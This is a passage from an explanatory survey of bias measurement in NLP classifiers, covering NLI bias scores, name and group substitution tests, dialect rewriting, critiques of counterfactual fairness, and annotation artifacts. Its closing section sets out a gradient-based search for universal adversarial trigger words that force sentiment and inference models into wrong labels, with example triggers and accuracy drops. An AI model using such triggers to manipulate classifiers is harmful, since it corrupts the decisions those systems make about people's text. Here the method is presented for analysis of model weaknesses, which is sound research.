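A classifier that predicts that "The nurse is playing tennis" entails "The woman is playing tennis" makes an error that fits the stereotype that nurses are women. Predicting a contradiction is just as wrong but doesn't fit the stereotype. Fraction neutral counts both errors equally. *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference* (Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2023) proposed a score that uses all three labels.

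They divided their pairs into three sets:

- In stereotyped pairs, such as nurse and woman, the biased label is entailment.
- In reversed pairs, such as nurse and man, it is contradiction.
- In pairs with no clear stereotype, such as accountant and man, either label may indicate bias.

The bias score is

*s* = (*e*ₚ + *c*ₐ + 1 − *n*ₙ) / 3,

where *e*ₚ is the share of stereotyped pairs labelled entailment, *c*ₐ is the share of reversed pairs labelled contradiction and *n*ₙ is the share of the remaining pairs labelled neutral. The English test has 5,420 pairs, which combine 271 occupations with ten image captions and the words "man" and "woman". There are similar tests in Japanese and Chinese.

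To check the new score, Anantaprayoon and colleagues fine-tuned models on data with deliberately wrong labels and varied the share of those labels that fitted the stereotype. For English BERT, that share had a correlation of 0.999 with the new score and −0.263 with fraction neutral, reversed so that high values mean more bias. The test was easy for the new score to pass because the wrong labels followed the same rule as the score. The researchers concede that such a narrow set-up may produce a nearly perfect correlation.

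Their breakdown by label is more informative. English BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI in the usual way, predicted entailment for 82.1% of stereotyped pairs and 4.2% of reversed ones. It predicted contradiction for 1.7% of stereotyped pairs and 50.1% of reversed ones. A general tendency to predict one label could not produce this pattern.

A high score can still result from ordinary error rather than bias. A Chinese RoBERTa model predicted contradiction for 94.3% of stereotyped pairs, 96.8% of reversed ones and 92.0% of the rest. It hardly distinguished between the sets, yet its score of 0.634 made it look slightly more biased than English BERT, which scored 0.621. A model that always answered "contradiction" would score (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.667. Anantaprayoon and colleagues recognised from the breakdown that the Chinese results were inconclusive, and they suspect that the Chinese training data contained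 too few sentences about gender.

### Real premises and stereotyped hypotheses

The tests above look for a stereotype in the choice of one word. *On Measuring Social Biases in Prompt-Based Multi-Task Learning* (Akyürek, Paik and colleagues, 2022) introduces BBNLI, a benchmark meant to test more complicated reasoning. Its premises come from news sites, tabloids, religious texts and other published sources, and the researchers wrote the hypotheses by hand. One premise is "Men outnumber women in many surgical specialties in the US and U.K." The hypothesis is "Most patients will likely prefer surgeons who are men due to expertise." The correct label is neutral, because we can't infer patients' preferences from the number of male surgeons.

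BBNLI covers 16 stereotypes about gender, race and religion, and every stereotyped hypothesis has a version with the groups swapped. Two doctoral students in psychology independently labelled a fifth of the pairs and agreed almost perfectly. The benchmark also contains control hypotheses that involve no stereotype, and the premise clearly entails or contradicts some of them.

Its bias score is

(2*A* − 1) × (1 − accuracy),

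where *A* is the share of all entailments and contradictions that fit the stereotype. An entailment fits it when the hypothesis is stereotyped, and a contradiction fits it when the groups are swapped. The score runs from −1 to 1, although Akyürek and colleagues multiply it by 100.

T0, a prompted model with 11 billion parameters that had not been trained on inference, almost never answered "neutral", so nearly all its answers were wrong. Yet its average bias score was only 6.79 out of 100. A model that never answers "neutral" gets this score when about 53% of its answers fit the stereotype and 47% go against it, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. T0 was not simply guessing, because it labelled about 60% of the control hypotheses correctly.

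The average also combines very different results. The score was 19.87 for the stereotype that women are homemakers and −0.34 for the one that surgeons are men. When the researchers turned the hypotheses into questions, a format T0 had seen in training, the average rose to 19.41.

### A harder version of the benchmark

BBNLI was too easy for models fine-tuned on inference. In *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023) tested four such models on about 2,300 BBNLI pairs and found an average accuracy of 95.3%. They noticed that small changes in wording could still produce errors, so they built a larger benchmark, BBNLI-next, in four steps.

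1. **Word variations.** They hid a word in a hypothesis, such as "equipped" in "Women are equipped poorly compared to men for software engineering", and had BERT suggest 20 replacements. The premises stayed the same.
2. **Filtering.** They gave the new pairs to ELECTRA, RoBERTa and BART and kept only those that at least one of these models got wrong. They left ALBERT out of this step to see whether the remaining pairs would also be hard for a model that had not helped to select them.
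3. **Human checks.** One of the researchers spent about 16 hours reading more than 5,000 hypotheses and rejected 1,463 of them. Most of the rejected ones made sense but expressed no stereotype, such as a claim that electricity use had risen among white people. Two researchers then labelled the direction of the stereotype in the remaining pairs, agreed on 93.7% and discarded the rest.
4. **Added counterfactuals.** They swapped the group in each hypothesis and added the new version if the dataset did not already contain it. They did not filter these additions.

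The resulting 12,860 pairs are spread unevenly over the stereotypes, with 2,232 about men as breadwinners but only eight about Black people and crime.

| Model | Used in filtering | Accuracy on BBNLI | Accuracy on BBNLI-next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | Yes | 91.8% | 33.8% |
| BART | Yes | 96.4% | 60.2% |
| RoBERTa | Yes | 97.4% | 67.3% |
| ALBERT | No | 95.7% | 68.9% |
| Average | | 95.3% | 57.5% |

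### How much of the fall came from filtering

Keeping only the sentences that at least one model gets wrong lowers those models' accuracy, even if the new sentences are no harder than the old ones. Suppose three models each get 5% of sentences wrong, and their errors are independent. At least one of them will be wrong on 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of sentences. On those sentences, each model's error rate is 5 / 14.3 = 35%, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 65%. A fourth model with independent errors would still score 95%.

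ALBERT, a fourth model whose errors the filter did not use to select pairs, lost 27 points of accuracy. It must therefore share some errors with the other three models, which is unsurprising because all four learned from the same inference datasets. ALBERT's result shows that the hard pairs are also hard for a related model, but it doesn't show how accurate ALBERT would have been on the new wordings without filtering.

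For the other three models, the published counts give a rough estimate of the effect of the new wordings alone. The first step produced 4,156 incomplete pairs with 20 suggestions each, or about 83,000 candidates if none were duplicates. ELECTRA got 9,322 of them wrong (11%), BART 4,751 (6%) and RoBERTa 3,720 (4%). On the original benchmark, their error rates were 8%, 4% and 3%. The new wordings therefore seem to have raised error rates by only two or three points, and the filter accounts for most of the rest of the increase. The estimate is imprecise because some of the candidates made no sense or expressed no stereotype.

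Baldini and colleagues filtered the pairs because a correct answer reveals no bias and a person had to check every pair. Filtering collects failures efficiently, but the 57.5% is weak evidence of how often these models would fail on ordinary text.

### Separating bias from group-insensitive error

Baldini and colleagues also replaced the bias score with measures based on pairs of hypotheses. A group-insensitive error is a wrong prediction that stays the same when the group in the text is changed. Suppose the premise is that men hold 80% of software engineering jobs, and the two hypotheses are "Women are less talented for jobs in software engineering" and the same sentence about men. The correct label for both is neutral. The possible errors include these:

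| Label for "women" | Label for "men" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | One error that fits the stereotype |
| Entailment | Contradiction | Two errors that fit the stereotype |
| Neutral | Entailment | One error against the stereotype |
| Contradiction | Entailment | Two errors against the stereotype |
| Entailment | Entailment | Two group-insensitive errors |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | Two group-insensitive errors |

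In a real example, the premise is that the wealth gap between Black and white Americans continues a trend of several decades. A model predicted that this contradicts "White people live in clean and stable households", and it predicted the same for the matching sentence about Black people. Counted separately, the first error would go against the stereotype and the second would fit it. The pair-based measures count both as group-insensitive.

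Dividing each count by the total number of hypotheses gives three rates that add up to the model's error rate. The error rates below differ by up to about two points from those implied by the accuracies above.

| Model | All errors | Fit the stereotype | Against the stereotype | Group-insensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 29.8% | 7.5% | 7.3% | 15.0% |
| ELECTRA | 66.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% | 49.3% |
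| RoBERTa | 31.6% | 9.8% | 8.9% | 12.9% |
| BART | 37.6% | 7.9% | 7.4% | 22.4% |

ELECTRA shows most clearly why the distinction matters. Its error rate on the hypotheses about religion was 76.3%, and every error was group-insensitive, meaning that its label stayed the same when the religion changed. Counting the hypotheses separately had made it look strongly biased in both directions, with about 38% of labels fitting the stereotypes and 38% going against them. The other three models changed some of their labels on the same pairs. On race, ELECTRA's errors look much more like bias, since 24.8% of its labels fitted the stereotype and only 2.1% went against it.

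A label can change with the group even without a stereotype, because an erratic classifier will also give the two hypotheses different labels, in both directions about equally often. ALBERT's 7.5% and 7.3% are consistent with this, but they could also result from real biases that point in opposite directions for different stereotypes. As with sentiment scores, changing the wording but not the group would help distinguish erratic labelling from bias.

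Errors that a classifier makes regardless of group can also do harm. If a tool wrongly labels an article for its readers as supporting the claim that Muslim women are oppressed by their husbands, it spreads a stereotype, even if it would have made the same mistake about Christian women. The measures also use only labels, so they miss cases in which both hypotheses get the same wrong label but with very different probabilities.

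### Prompted models

Baldini and colleagues also tested four prompted models on BBNLI-next: Mixtral, Merlinite and two sizes of Llama 3. In one prompt they asked whether the hypothesis was true given the premise, and in the other whether the premise entailed it. Between 3% and 7.4% of the answers were biased, depending on the model and prompt.

These figures are not comparable with the error rates of the fine-tuned models. The prompts called for "yes" or "no", and "no" is correct whether the model classifies the hypothesis as neutral or as a contradiction. If a model wrongly classified it as a contradiction, the error would therefore not be counted.

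Some stereotypes produced biased answers much more often than average. With the first prompt, 17.9% of the smaller Llama model's answers about men as programmers were biased, as were 19.4% of Mixtral's answers about women as homemakers. For Merlinite, 28.7% of answers about Black people and drug use were biased with the first prompt, but only 8.9% with the second.

Small changes to the hypothesis could also change the answer. Given a premise about the shortage of women in software engineering, the smaller Llama model answered "yes" when the hypothesis called women "less competitive" for these jobs and "no" when it called them "less available". Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (*The Missing Minimal Pair*, 2026) found a similar problem in tests that compare the probabilities a language model assigns to two sentences. Expressing the same stereotype with a different attribute could give contradictory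 results, so they recommend varying both the group and the attribute.

Sun and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They first looked for single features that influence GPT-5.1's labels. When the hypothesis mentioned a man, GPT-5.1 still leaned towards entailment if the premise mentioned a mostly male occupation, and towards contradiction if the occupation was mostly female.

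They then wrote 6,000 pairs that combine the first of these features with four others that also encourage a prediction of entailment, such as high overlap in wording. The three models labelled 55% to 63% of these pairs correctly, and extended reasoning improved their accuracy by only one or two points. On pairs with just three of the five features, accuracy was 71% to 88%. Because the features occur together, these results do not show how many of the errors were due to gender.

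The neutral labels in this test are also debatable. In a typical pair, the premise is that Alex is a constable and does something, and the hypothesis is that "he" might do it. Sun and colleagues count this as neutral because Alex could be a woman, but many readers would assume that "he" refers to Alex and choose entailment. A model that always made this assumption would get every neutral pair wrong, which would limit its accuracy to 67% because a third of the pairs are neutral. The debatable labels can't explain all the errors, because the models also did badly on pairs whose correct label was contradiction.

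## Changing the group in real sentences

Few customers or journalists write sentences like those in a template test. Researchers who want more natural material take texts people have already written and change only the group mentioned. The method has four steps.

1. Find a text that mentions a person or group, using a list of identity terms or software that recognises names.
2. Replace the name or term, along with any words that depend on it. If "Jake" becomes "Julia", then "his" has to become "her".
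3. Check that the new text makes sense and that its correct label is still the same.
4. Run the classifier on both versions and compare the scores or labels.

A company can apply this method to the texts its classifier handles every day, and the method needs no new labels as long as the swap leaves the correct label unchanged. The third step causes the most trouble because the original writers did not expect the names to change.

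### Famous names in online comments

Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 comments each from Facebook posts by politicians, Facebook posts by other public figures, Reddit, and the forums of Fitocracy, a fitness site. Each comment had at most 50 words and contained a pronoun such as "he" or "her". They replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial celebrities, whom they chose by how often people edited their Wikipedia pages. They started from pronouns because comments found by searching for particular names would reflect what people tend to write about those celebrities.

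The simplest example is "I hate" followed by a name. On a scale from −1 to +1, a sentiment model scored the sentence −0.60 for Rihanna, −0.40 for Taylor Swift, −0.30 for Justin Timberlake and −0.10 for Katy Perry, although the writer's attitude is the same each time. A second model, which scored toxicity from 0 to 1, scored the sentence highest for Timberlake (0.90) and lowest for Rihanna (0.69).

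To find out how often a name changed the toxicity label, they used the Jaccard distance. If *A* is the set of comments labelled toxic before the swap and *B* is the set labelled toxic afterwards, the distance is

1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The average distance over all names was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the cut-off for "toxic". Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of toxic comments could change their label, but that is probably too high. If the model labels 100 comments toxic, and after the swap 25 lose the label while 25 others gain it, then 75 comments are in both sets and 125 are in at least one. The distance is therefore 0.40, although only 25% of the comments first labelled toxic lost their label.

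A name can also carry meaning that a classifier ought to use. "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept some such pairs because they look for trends across thousands of comments, but these pairs still inflate the measured sensitivity.

### When the label should change

Garg and colleagues studied the same problem in toxic-comment classifiers, using 50 identity terms. Their ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Neither sentence insults anyone, so the difference is a fault in the classifier.

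Changing the group in a sentence should sometimes change the classifier's output. People often use "gay" as an insult in internet forums, but they don't use "straight" that way, so a classifier that gave "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" the same score would be wrong about one of them. Garg and colleagues call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual.

They had no reliable way to detect these pairs automatically, so they used a rule of thumb. Most substitutions will leave a comment non-toxic if people have already judged it non-toxic, whereas a toxic comment may be toxic only because it names a particular group. They therefore concentrated on short non-toxic comments, where a swap changed the score by an average of 0.140. The average change for toxic comments was 0.241, but some of that change may be justified.

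Ignoring the asymmetry can introduce errors. Garg and colleagues trained another classifier with a penalty for scoring swapped comments differently, and it gave both "Some people are" sentences a score of 0.14. On toxic comments that contained identity terms, it got 83 wrong that the ordinary classifier had got right, and one of the researchers judged 27 of these to be asymmetric. It also corrected 20 of the ordinary classifier's errors, none of which involved an asymmetric pair.

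The rule of thumb may not work for sentiment, because Garg and colleagues do not expect the asymmetric cases to fall so neatly under one label. Judging every pair separately would solve this, but it takes more work. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in race or gender, and had a language model label each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. The model followed rules that the researchers had developed with domain experts. The pairs test a chatbot's open-ended answers, but the same kind of labelling would work for a classifier.

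### Generating the tests automatically

*BiasFinder*, by Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, automates all four steps for sentiment classifiers. To test for gender bias, the program finds the names in a text and uses coreference resolution to find the pronouns and phrases that refer to the same person. It discards any text that seems to mention more than one person, because coreference software makes mistakes. It then writes versions of the remaining texts with 30 common American men's names and 30 women's names. The program counts a man's version and a woman's version of the same text as a failing pair if the classifier labels them differently.

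The researchers fine-tuned five models on IMDb film reviews and again on tweets, then compared their program with the emotional sentences from the Equity Evaluation Corpus. The figures for failing pairs below are averages over the five models. The last two rows are estimates from the published counts, assuming each text has equal numbers of male and female versions.

| | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
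| Real texts used by BiasFinder | 3,015 | 1,769 |
| Versions generated from them | 153,866 | 63,104 |
| Failing pairs, BiasFinder | 8,470 | 24,883 |
| Failing pairs, templates | 4,588 | 422 |
| Share of possible pairs that fail, BiasFinder | at most 0.4% | at most 4.4% |
| Share of possible pairs that fail, templates | 3.6% | 0.3% |

Asyrofi and colleagues conclude from the counts that BiasFinder is better at exposing bias. But a text with 30 male and 30 female versions yields 900 pairs, so a program that generates more versions will find more failures even if the classifier rarely makes them. The models trained on film reviews failed on a much smaller share of pairs from real reviews than from templates, probably because a review contains many other signs of the writer's opinion and one name makes little difference. For tweets, which are short, the failure rate was higher on real texts than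 on templates.

Accuracy did not reliably predict the number of failures. Muppet, a version of RoBERTa, was the most accurate model on reviews (95.3%) and had the fewest failing pairs. On tweets it was the second most accurate (85.7%) but had the most failing pairs (51,569).

Two native English speakers rated samples of the generated texts for fluency from 1 to 3. The gender versions averaged 2.61, and the versions with names from different countries averaged 3. Versions with a different occupation averaged only 1.77, below the researchers' passable score of 2. One changed the "driver of the tour car" to the "secretary of the tour car". The occupation test also produced by far the most failing pairs on film reviews, about 145,000 per model. Some of these failures may be due to odd English, and others may be reasonable responses to a change in the sentence's meaning.

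### Names from different countries

In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) tested four publicly downloadable classifiers that companies commonly use on Twitter data, one each for sentiment, emotion, hate speech and offensive language. They used software to find people's names in 8,891 randomly chosen English tweets. For each country, they then made 50 versions of each tweet by replacing the names with common ones from that country, keeping the person's gender the same.

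The table shows how much the number of tweets with a given label rose or fell compared with the original tweets.

| Names from | Anger | Optimism | Negative sentiment | Hate speech | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +2.7% | +0.6% | +5.4% | +23.5% | +4.8% |
| United States | +4.0% | −0.5% | +5.0% | +22.0% | +6.1% |
| India | +8.7% | −6.1% | +7.9% | +10.0% | −1.6% |
| Italy | −0.9% | −15.5% | +7.1% | +12.5% | +2.5% |
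| Poland | −2.4% | −13.7% | +3.4% | +9.5% | −1.3% |
| Morocco | +60.3% | −33.2% | +4.2% | +2.0% | −4.9% |

These are relative changes, so their importance depends on how common each label was originally. The emotion classifier gives every tweet one of four labels (joy, optimism, anger or sadness), so the number of tweets gained by some labels must equal the number lost by others. The figures for several countries therefore imply that about 18% of the original tweets were labelled angry. Moroccan names raised that share to about 29%, a large change for any company that monitors anger.

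The increase in hate speech labels is less serious than it looks, because it amounts to about two tweets in every thousand. With British names, the number of tweets labelled hateful rose by 23.5%, while the number of other tweets fell by only 0.2%. Tweets labelled hateful must therefore have made up somewhat under 1% of the total.

No country's names did worst on every classifier. Moroccan names produced the most anger labels but the fewest offensive language labels, and tweets with British and American names were among the most likely to be labeled hate speech. Negative sentiment rose for every country, including the United Kingdom and the United States. Barriere and Cifuentes attribute this rise to the substitution itself, which can make tweets slightly unnatural, so comparisons between countries are safer than comparisons with the original tweets.

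Part of the effect may come from how familiar a name is. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. Among versions of the same tweet, higher perplexity went with a lower probability of positive sentiment, but the correlation was weak, averaging −0.14 overall, −0.18 for British names and −0.08 for Moroccan ones. Unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain much, and it would not explain why Moroccan names had such an extreme effect on anger when Turkish names raised it by only 4.8%. Names are imperfect signals of a country, and a few unusual entries in the Moroccan list could be responsible. Separate results for each name would show whether they are.

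### Politicians' names and prompted models

*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) used the method on seven large language models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama and Qwen. The models judged the sentiment a sentence expresses towards a particular person. For "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", the answer should be the same whoever X is.

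The researchers chose 450 sentences from European news, 150 each labelled positive, neutral and negative. They excluded sentences that a new name would make false or ungrammatical, such as any containing "US President Donald Trump". They wrote male and female forms of each sentence and inserted the names of 1,319 politicians. With six languages and seven models, this produced nearly 25 million predictions.

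They measured inconsistency with entropy, which is zero when every name gets the same label and rises as the labels become more mixed. For one sentence it is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + *p*₃ log *p*₃),

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the shares of names for which the model answers positive, neutral and negative. With logarithms to base 2, a sentence that is neutral for 90% of names and negative for 10% has an entropy of 0.47. The highest possible value is 1.58, when the labels are equally common. The overall score is the average over all sentences.

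Every model was inconsistent in every language. Entropy doesn't show which politicians a model favours, so the researchers also compared average sentiment by political position. The models rated sentences with the names of left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians more positively, and those with right-wing and far-right names more negatively. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian.

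Larger models were more accurate but also more biased. Qwen with 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 70 billion showed stronger political preferences than their versions with 7 and 8 billion, so a developer who switched to the larger model for accuracy would also get a larger disparity.

Elbouanani and colleagues replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country to test whether the models were responding to politics or just to the names. The political differences mostly disappeared, and in most cases accuracy rose slightly. Small differences remained, with the models rating women's names a little higher than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names lower. This is good evidence that what the models had learned about particular politicians affected how they classified the sentence. It also suggests a simple remedy, replacing real names before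 classification, although this removes context that some sentences need.

A prompted model can also reply in full sentences, which makes two outputs harder to compare. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a framework that treats each comparison as a formal software test. The tester specifies the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's settings and how similar the two answers must be. A language model then writes pairs of prompts from a bank of 1,508 stereotypes. Generating prompts gives the tester more control and variety, but it loses the main advantage of substitution, which is that the test uses real text.

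With a required similarity of 0.9, CAFFE found failures in 87% of sentiment analysis pairs for GPT-4o mini, 92% for Mistral 7B and 99% for Llama 2 7B. These rates depend heavily on how CAFFE measures similarity. In an earlier comparison on other kinds of prompts, one method failed 75% of GPT-4o mini's pairs, while another, based on BERT, failed at most 6%. Parziale and colleagues chose the method that found the most failures, but they acknowledge that two answers can differ and both be appropriate, so some failures may not be real faults. To find out how many failures involve bias, a tester could run the same prompt twice and count how often the two answers fall below the required similarity. Asking the model for only a label would avoid much of this problem.

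### Rewriting benchmarks in African American English

All the tests described so far change the person a text mentions. Researchers can also change the apparent writer by rewriting the text in another dialect. In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) did this for seven tasks from the GLUE benchmark, including SST-2 and MultiNLI. The rewritten items keep their original labels, so researchers can compare accuracy on them directly with ordinary held-out accuracy.

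Their program applies rules for 11 features of African American English that linguists have documented. For example, it drops some forms of "to be" ("We better than before"), removes verb endings ("She study linguistics") and uses double negatives ("He don't have no camera"). It also replaces words and spellings using a dictionary of 1,988 word pairs, which the researchers derived from tweets and filtered by hand.

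Three people from Atlanta who speak the dialect judged each of 2,556 rewritten sentences. Depending on the feature tested, a majority accepted 91% to 98% of the changes, but all three agreed on only 58% to 85%. Speakers also helped build a more reliable "gold" test set by either approving the program's version of a sentence or writing their own.

Ziems and colleagues then tested RoBERTa models trained on the original benchmark and on both versions together.

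| Task | Training data | Standard English | Grammar rules only | All rules | Gold set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Standard | 94.6% | 93.2% | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| SST-2 | Both | 94.8% | 94.5% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 83.6% | 83.0% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| MultiNLI | Both | 83.8% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 83.3% |

On SST-2, the model trained on standard English lost 2.2 points of accuracy when the program applied all its rules. That is about the gap between BERT and RoBERTa in the tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, so speakers of the dialect get roughly the accuracy of an older model. Errors rose about 40%, from 54 to 76 per 1,000 sentences. On MultiNLI they rose about 5%, from 164 to 172. Training on both the standard and dialect versions recovered most of the loss without lowering accuracy on standard English.

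The gold results are harder to compare with ordinary accuracy because the gold sets contain different selections of sentences. The SST-2 gold set has only 592 sentences, so chance alone could move its result by about two points in either direction.

Accuracy can fall only slightly even when many predictions change. The researchers also applied one feature at a time to MultiNLI hypotheses and counted how often a correct prediction became wrong. New words and spellings caused about 290 new errors, which is 5.9% of the 4,902 cases they affected and 3% of a set of 9,682 pairs. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points even with all the rules applied, so the rewriting probably also corrected many wrong predictions. Double negatives caused new errors in 6.9% of cases. The most common mistake was to label a neutral hypothesis a contradiction, which suggests that the model treated the extra negative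 as a sign of disagreement.

The rewritten texts contain far more dialect features than most people would use at once, and Ziems and colleagues describe them as a stress test. The sentiment result has another problem, because one rule inserts the word "ass", as in "I divorced his ass", where it works almost like a pronoun. The program applied this rule to 31% of the SST-2 sentences, but the speakers found the construction sensitive and the researchers left it out of the validation. A sentiment classifier may well treat the word as negative. Such errors would matter to people who write this way, but if the rule overuses the word, the test will exaggerate how often the errors occur.

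*Multi-VALUE* (2022) extends the same approach to 50 English dialects, using 189 rules, but it tests question answering, translation and semantic parsing (turning sentences into formal commands) rather than sentiment or inference.

### Whether a word can stand for a group

All these tests depend on a researcher being able to change the group and leave everything else the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues against the usual view that racial discrimination is the difference in outcome between two cases that are identical except for race. Critics of this view often object that nobody can change a person's race, but Kohler-Hausmann's main objection is that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an action, as "cruel" does. To call an action discriminatory, we need an account of the social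 practices that make up a racial category and a moral theory of how people should be treated given those practices, and a causal comparison provides neither.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a related argument about causal diagrams. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of female applicants. Within departments, women's chances were about equal to men's or slightly better. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into. A standard causal diagram has an arrow from sex to admission and a second path through the choice of department. Analysts then estimate the direct effect of sex by changing sex while keeping the department fixed.

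This works only if each arrow can change without disturbing the others, an assumption called modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many supposed effects of sex, such as the fields that people expect women to enter, are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, rather than social differences caused by a separate trait. A researcher who holds all of these supposed effects fixed is no longer changing sex as a social category.

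For text classifiers, the best reply is that they respond to words, which a tester can change one at a time. Garg and colleagues make this point by distinguishing editing identity terms from altering anyone's identity. As in a template test, a gap between the scores for "Jamal" and "Greg" shows how the classifier responds to those two names. Audit studies of employers use similar reasoning, and according to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), many people regard them as the gold standard for detecting discrimination.

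Researchers often say that such studies measure the effect of perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, reply that we still have to say what someone perceives when they perceive race. They accept that tests for discrimination are possible, but only with a theory of what race is and what fair treatment requires. Classifiers raise the same difficulty, because a model's response to "Jamal" draws on everything it has learned from texts containing that name, including their topics and how their writers describe people, and no part of this is race on its own.

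The reply therefore supports the measurement but not every conclusion researchers draw from it. A difference in the classifier's output between "Jamal" and "Greg" is real whatever race turns out to be. Whether the difference is unjust depends on whether the classifier should have treated the two texts alike, and sometimes it should not, as with "That's so gay".

The objection has more force when a classifier passes the test. Suppose an employer uses a sentiment classifier to score letters of recommendation, and it rates "brilliant" above "caring". Changing "he" to "she" in any letter might not change the score. But if referees more often call men brilliant and women caring, women will still get lower scores, and a substitution test will not detect this because it doesn't change those adjectives. A researcher would have to compare real letters about women with real letters about men to find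 the disparity.

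## Trigger words found by search or planted in training

In a substitution test, a researcher chooses which words to change, so the test can find only biases that someone thought to look for. Researchers can also search for any word that pushes a classifier towards one label on almost every input. Most of these words don't name a social group, but they show how much a classifier with high held-out accuracy can depend on single words. Stereotypes can enter a dataset in the same way as these associations between words and labels.

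### Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

Two 2018 studies showed that a classifier can often tell whether a premise entails a hypothesis without reading the premise, even though the answer should depend on both. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypotheses alone. It chose the correct label for 67.0% of the SNLI test set, compared with 34.3% for a baseline that always chooses the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 52% to 54%, compared with about 35% for the baseline. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network and beat the same kind of baseline on six of the ten datasets they tried.

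The guesses succeed largely because of annotation artifacts. SNLI's workers developed quick ways to write the three hypotheses required for each photo caption. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the worker removed details and wrote that there were at least three people on the dock. For the neutral hypothesis, the worker added a purpose (the woman was providing for her family), and for the contradiction, the worker added "not". Workers could also easily contradict a caption about an activity by saying that the person was asleep, which makes "sleeping" a strong sign of contradiction.

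Gururangan and colleagues trace some of these habits to the example about two dogs in a field in the workers' instructions. The example's entailed hypothesis contains "animals" and "outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in the finished dataset.

A model can guess correctly without relying on an artifact. In one of Poliak and colleagues' datasets, a model could classify "experts" as sentient and a "campaign" as not sentient without seeing the premise. This distinction reflects knowledge about the world, but it still lets the model answer without inferring anything from the premise.

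To test whether ordinary classifiers also benefit from artifacts, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three standard models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on its hard pairs. On MultiNLI's main test set, the same model scored 87.6% on easy pairs and 64.1% on hard ones. Some hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons, such as ambiguity, so artifacts may not explain the whole gap. The model must also have used the premises, since it got most of the hard pairs right.

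### Searching for words that change almost any label

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, wrote a program that looks for a trigger to place in front of any text. It begins with a word such as "the" in front of a batch of texts that have the same correct label. It then uses the classifier's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output, to estimate which replacement words would do most to raise the probability of a chosen wrong label. The program keeps the best replacement and repeats the process with further batches. If *f*(*t*; *x*) is the classifier's output for text *x* with trigger *t* in front, and the loss *L* is low when the classifier confidently predicts the wrong label *ỹ*, the aim is to find the *t* that minimises

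average over all *x* of *L*(*ỹ*, *f*(*t*; *x*)).

Wallace and colleagues searched for trigger words that would make a sentiment classifier trained on SST-2 misclassify reviews, excluding words with an obvious sentiment, such as "amazing". Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive reviews lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%, and a one-word trigger lowered it to 46%. Adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" to negative reviews lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%.

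Fiennes is the surname of two British actors, and Blutarsky is a character in the film *Animal House*. The classifier presumably associated these names with a sentiment because of the texts they appeared in. A name can therefore change a score for reasons unrelated to race or gender, which can distort the results of bias tests that use names.

For natural language inference, the program placed a single word in front of the hypothesis. The table shows SNLI accuracy for two models used to guide the search and a third that the program never had access to.

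| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | Decomposable attention | Decomposable attention with ELMo (not used in search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | None | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Neutral | None | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | sleeps | 4.6% | 14.8% | 22.3% |
| Contradiction | None | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
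| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

The decomposable attention model labeled 99.43% of the entailed pairs as contradictions when "nobody" was added in front. The triggers worked about as well on the third model, so their effect isn't specific to one network.

### Triggers and word counts

The likely common cause is the training data. Gururangan and colleagues measured how strongly a word goes with a label by its pointwise mutual information (PMI):

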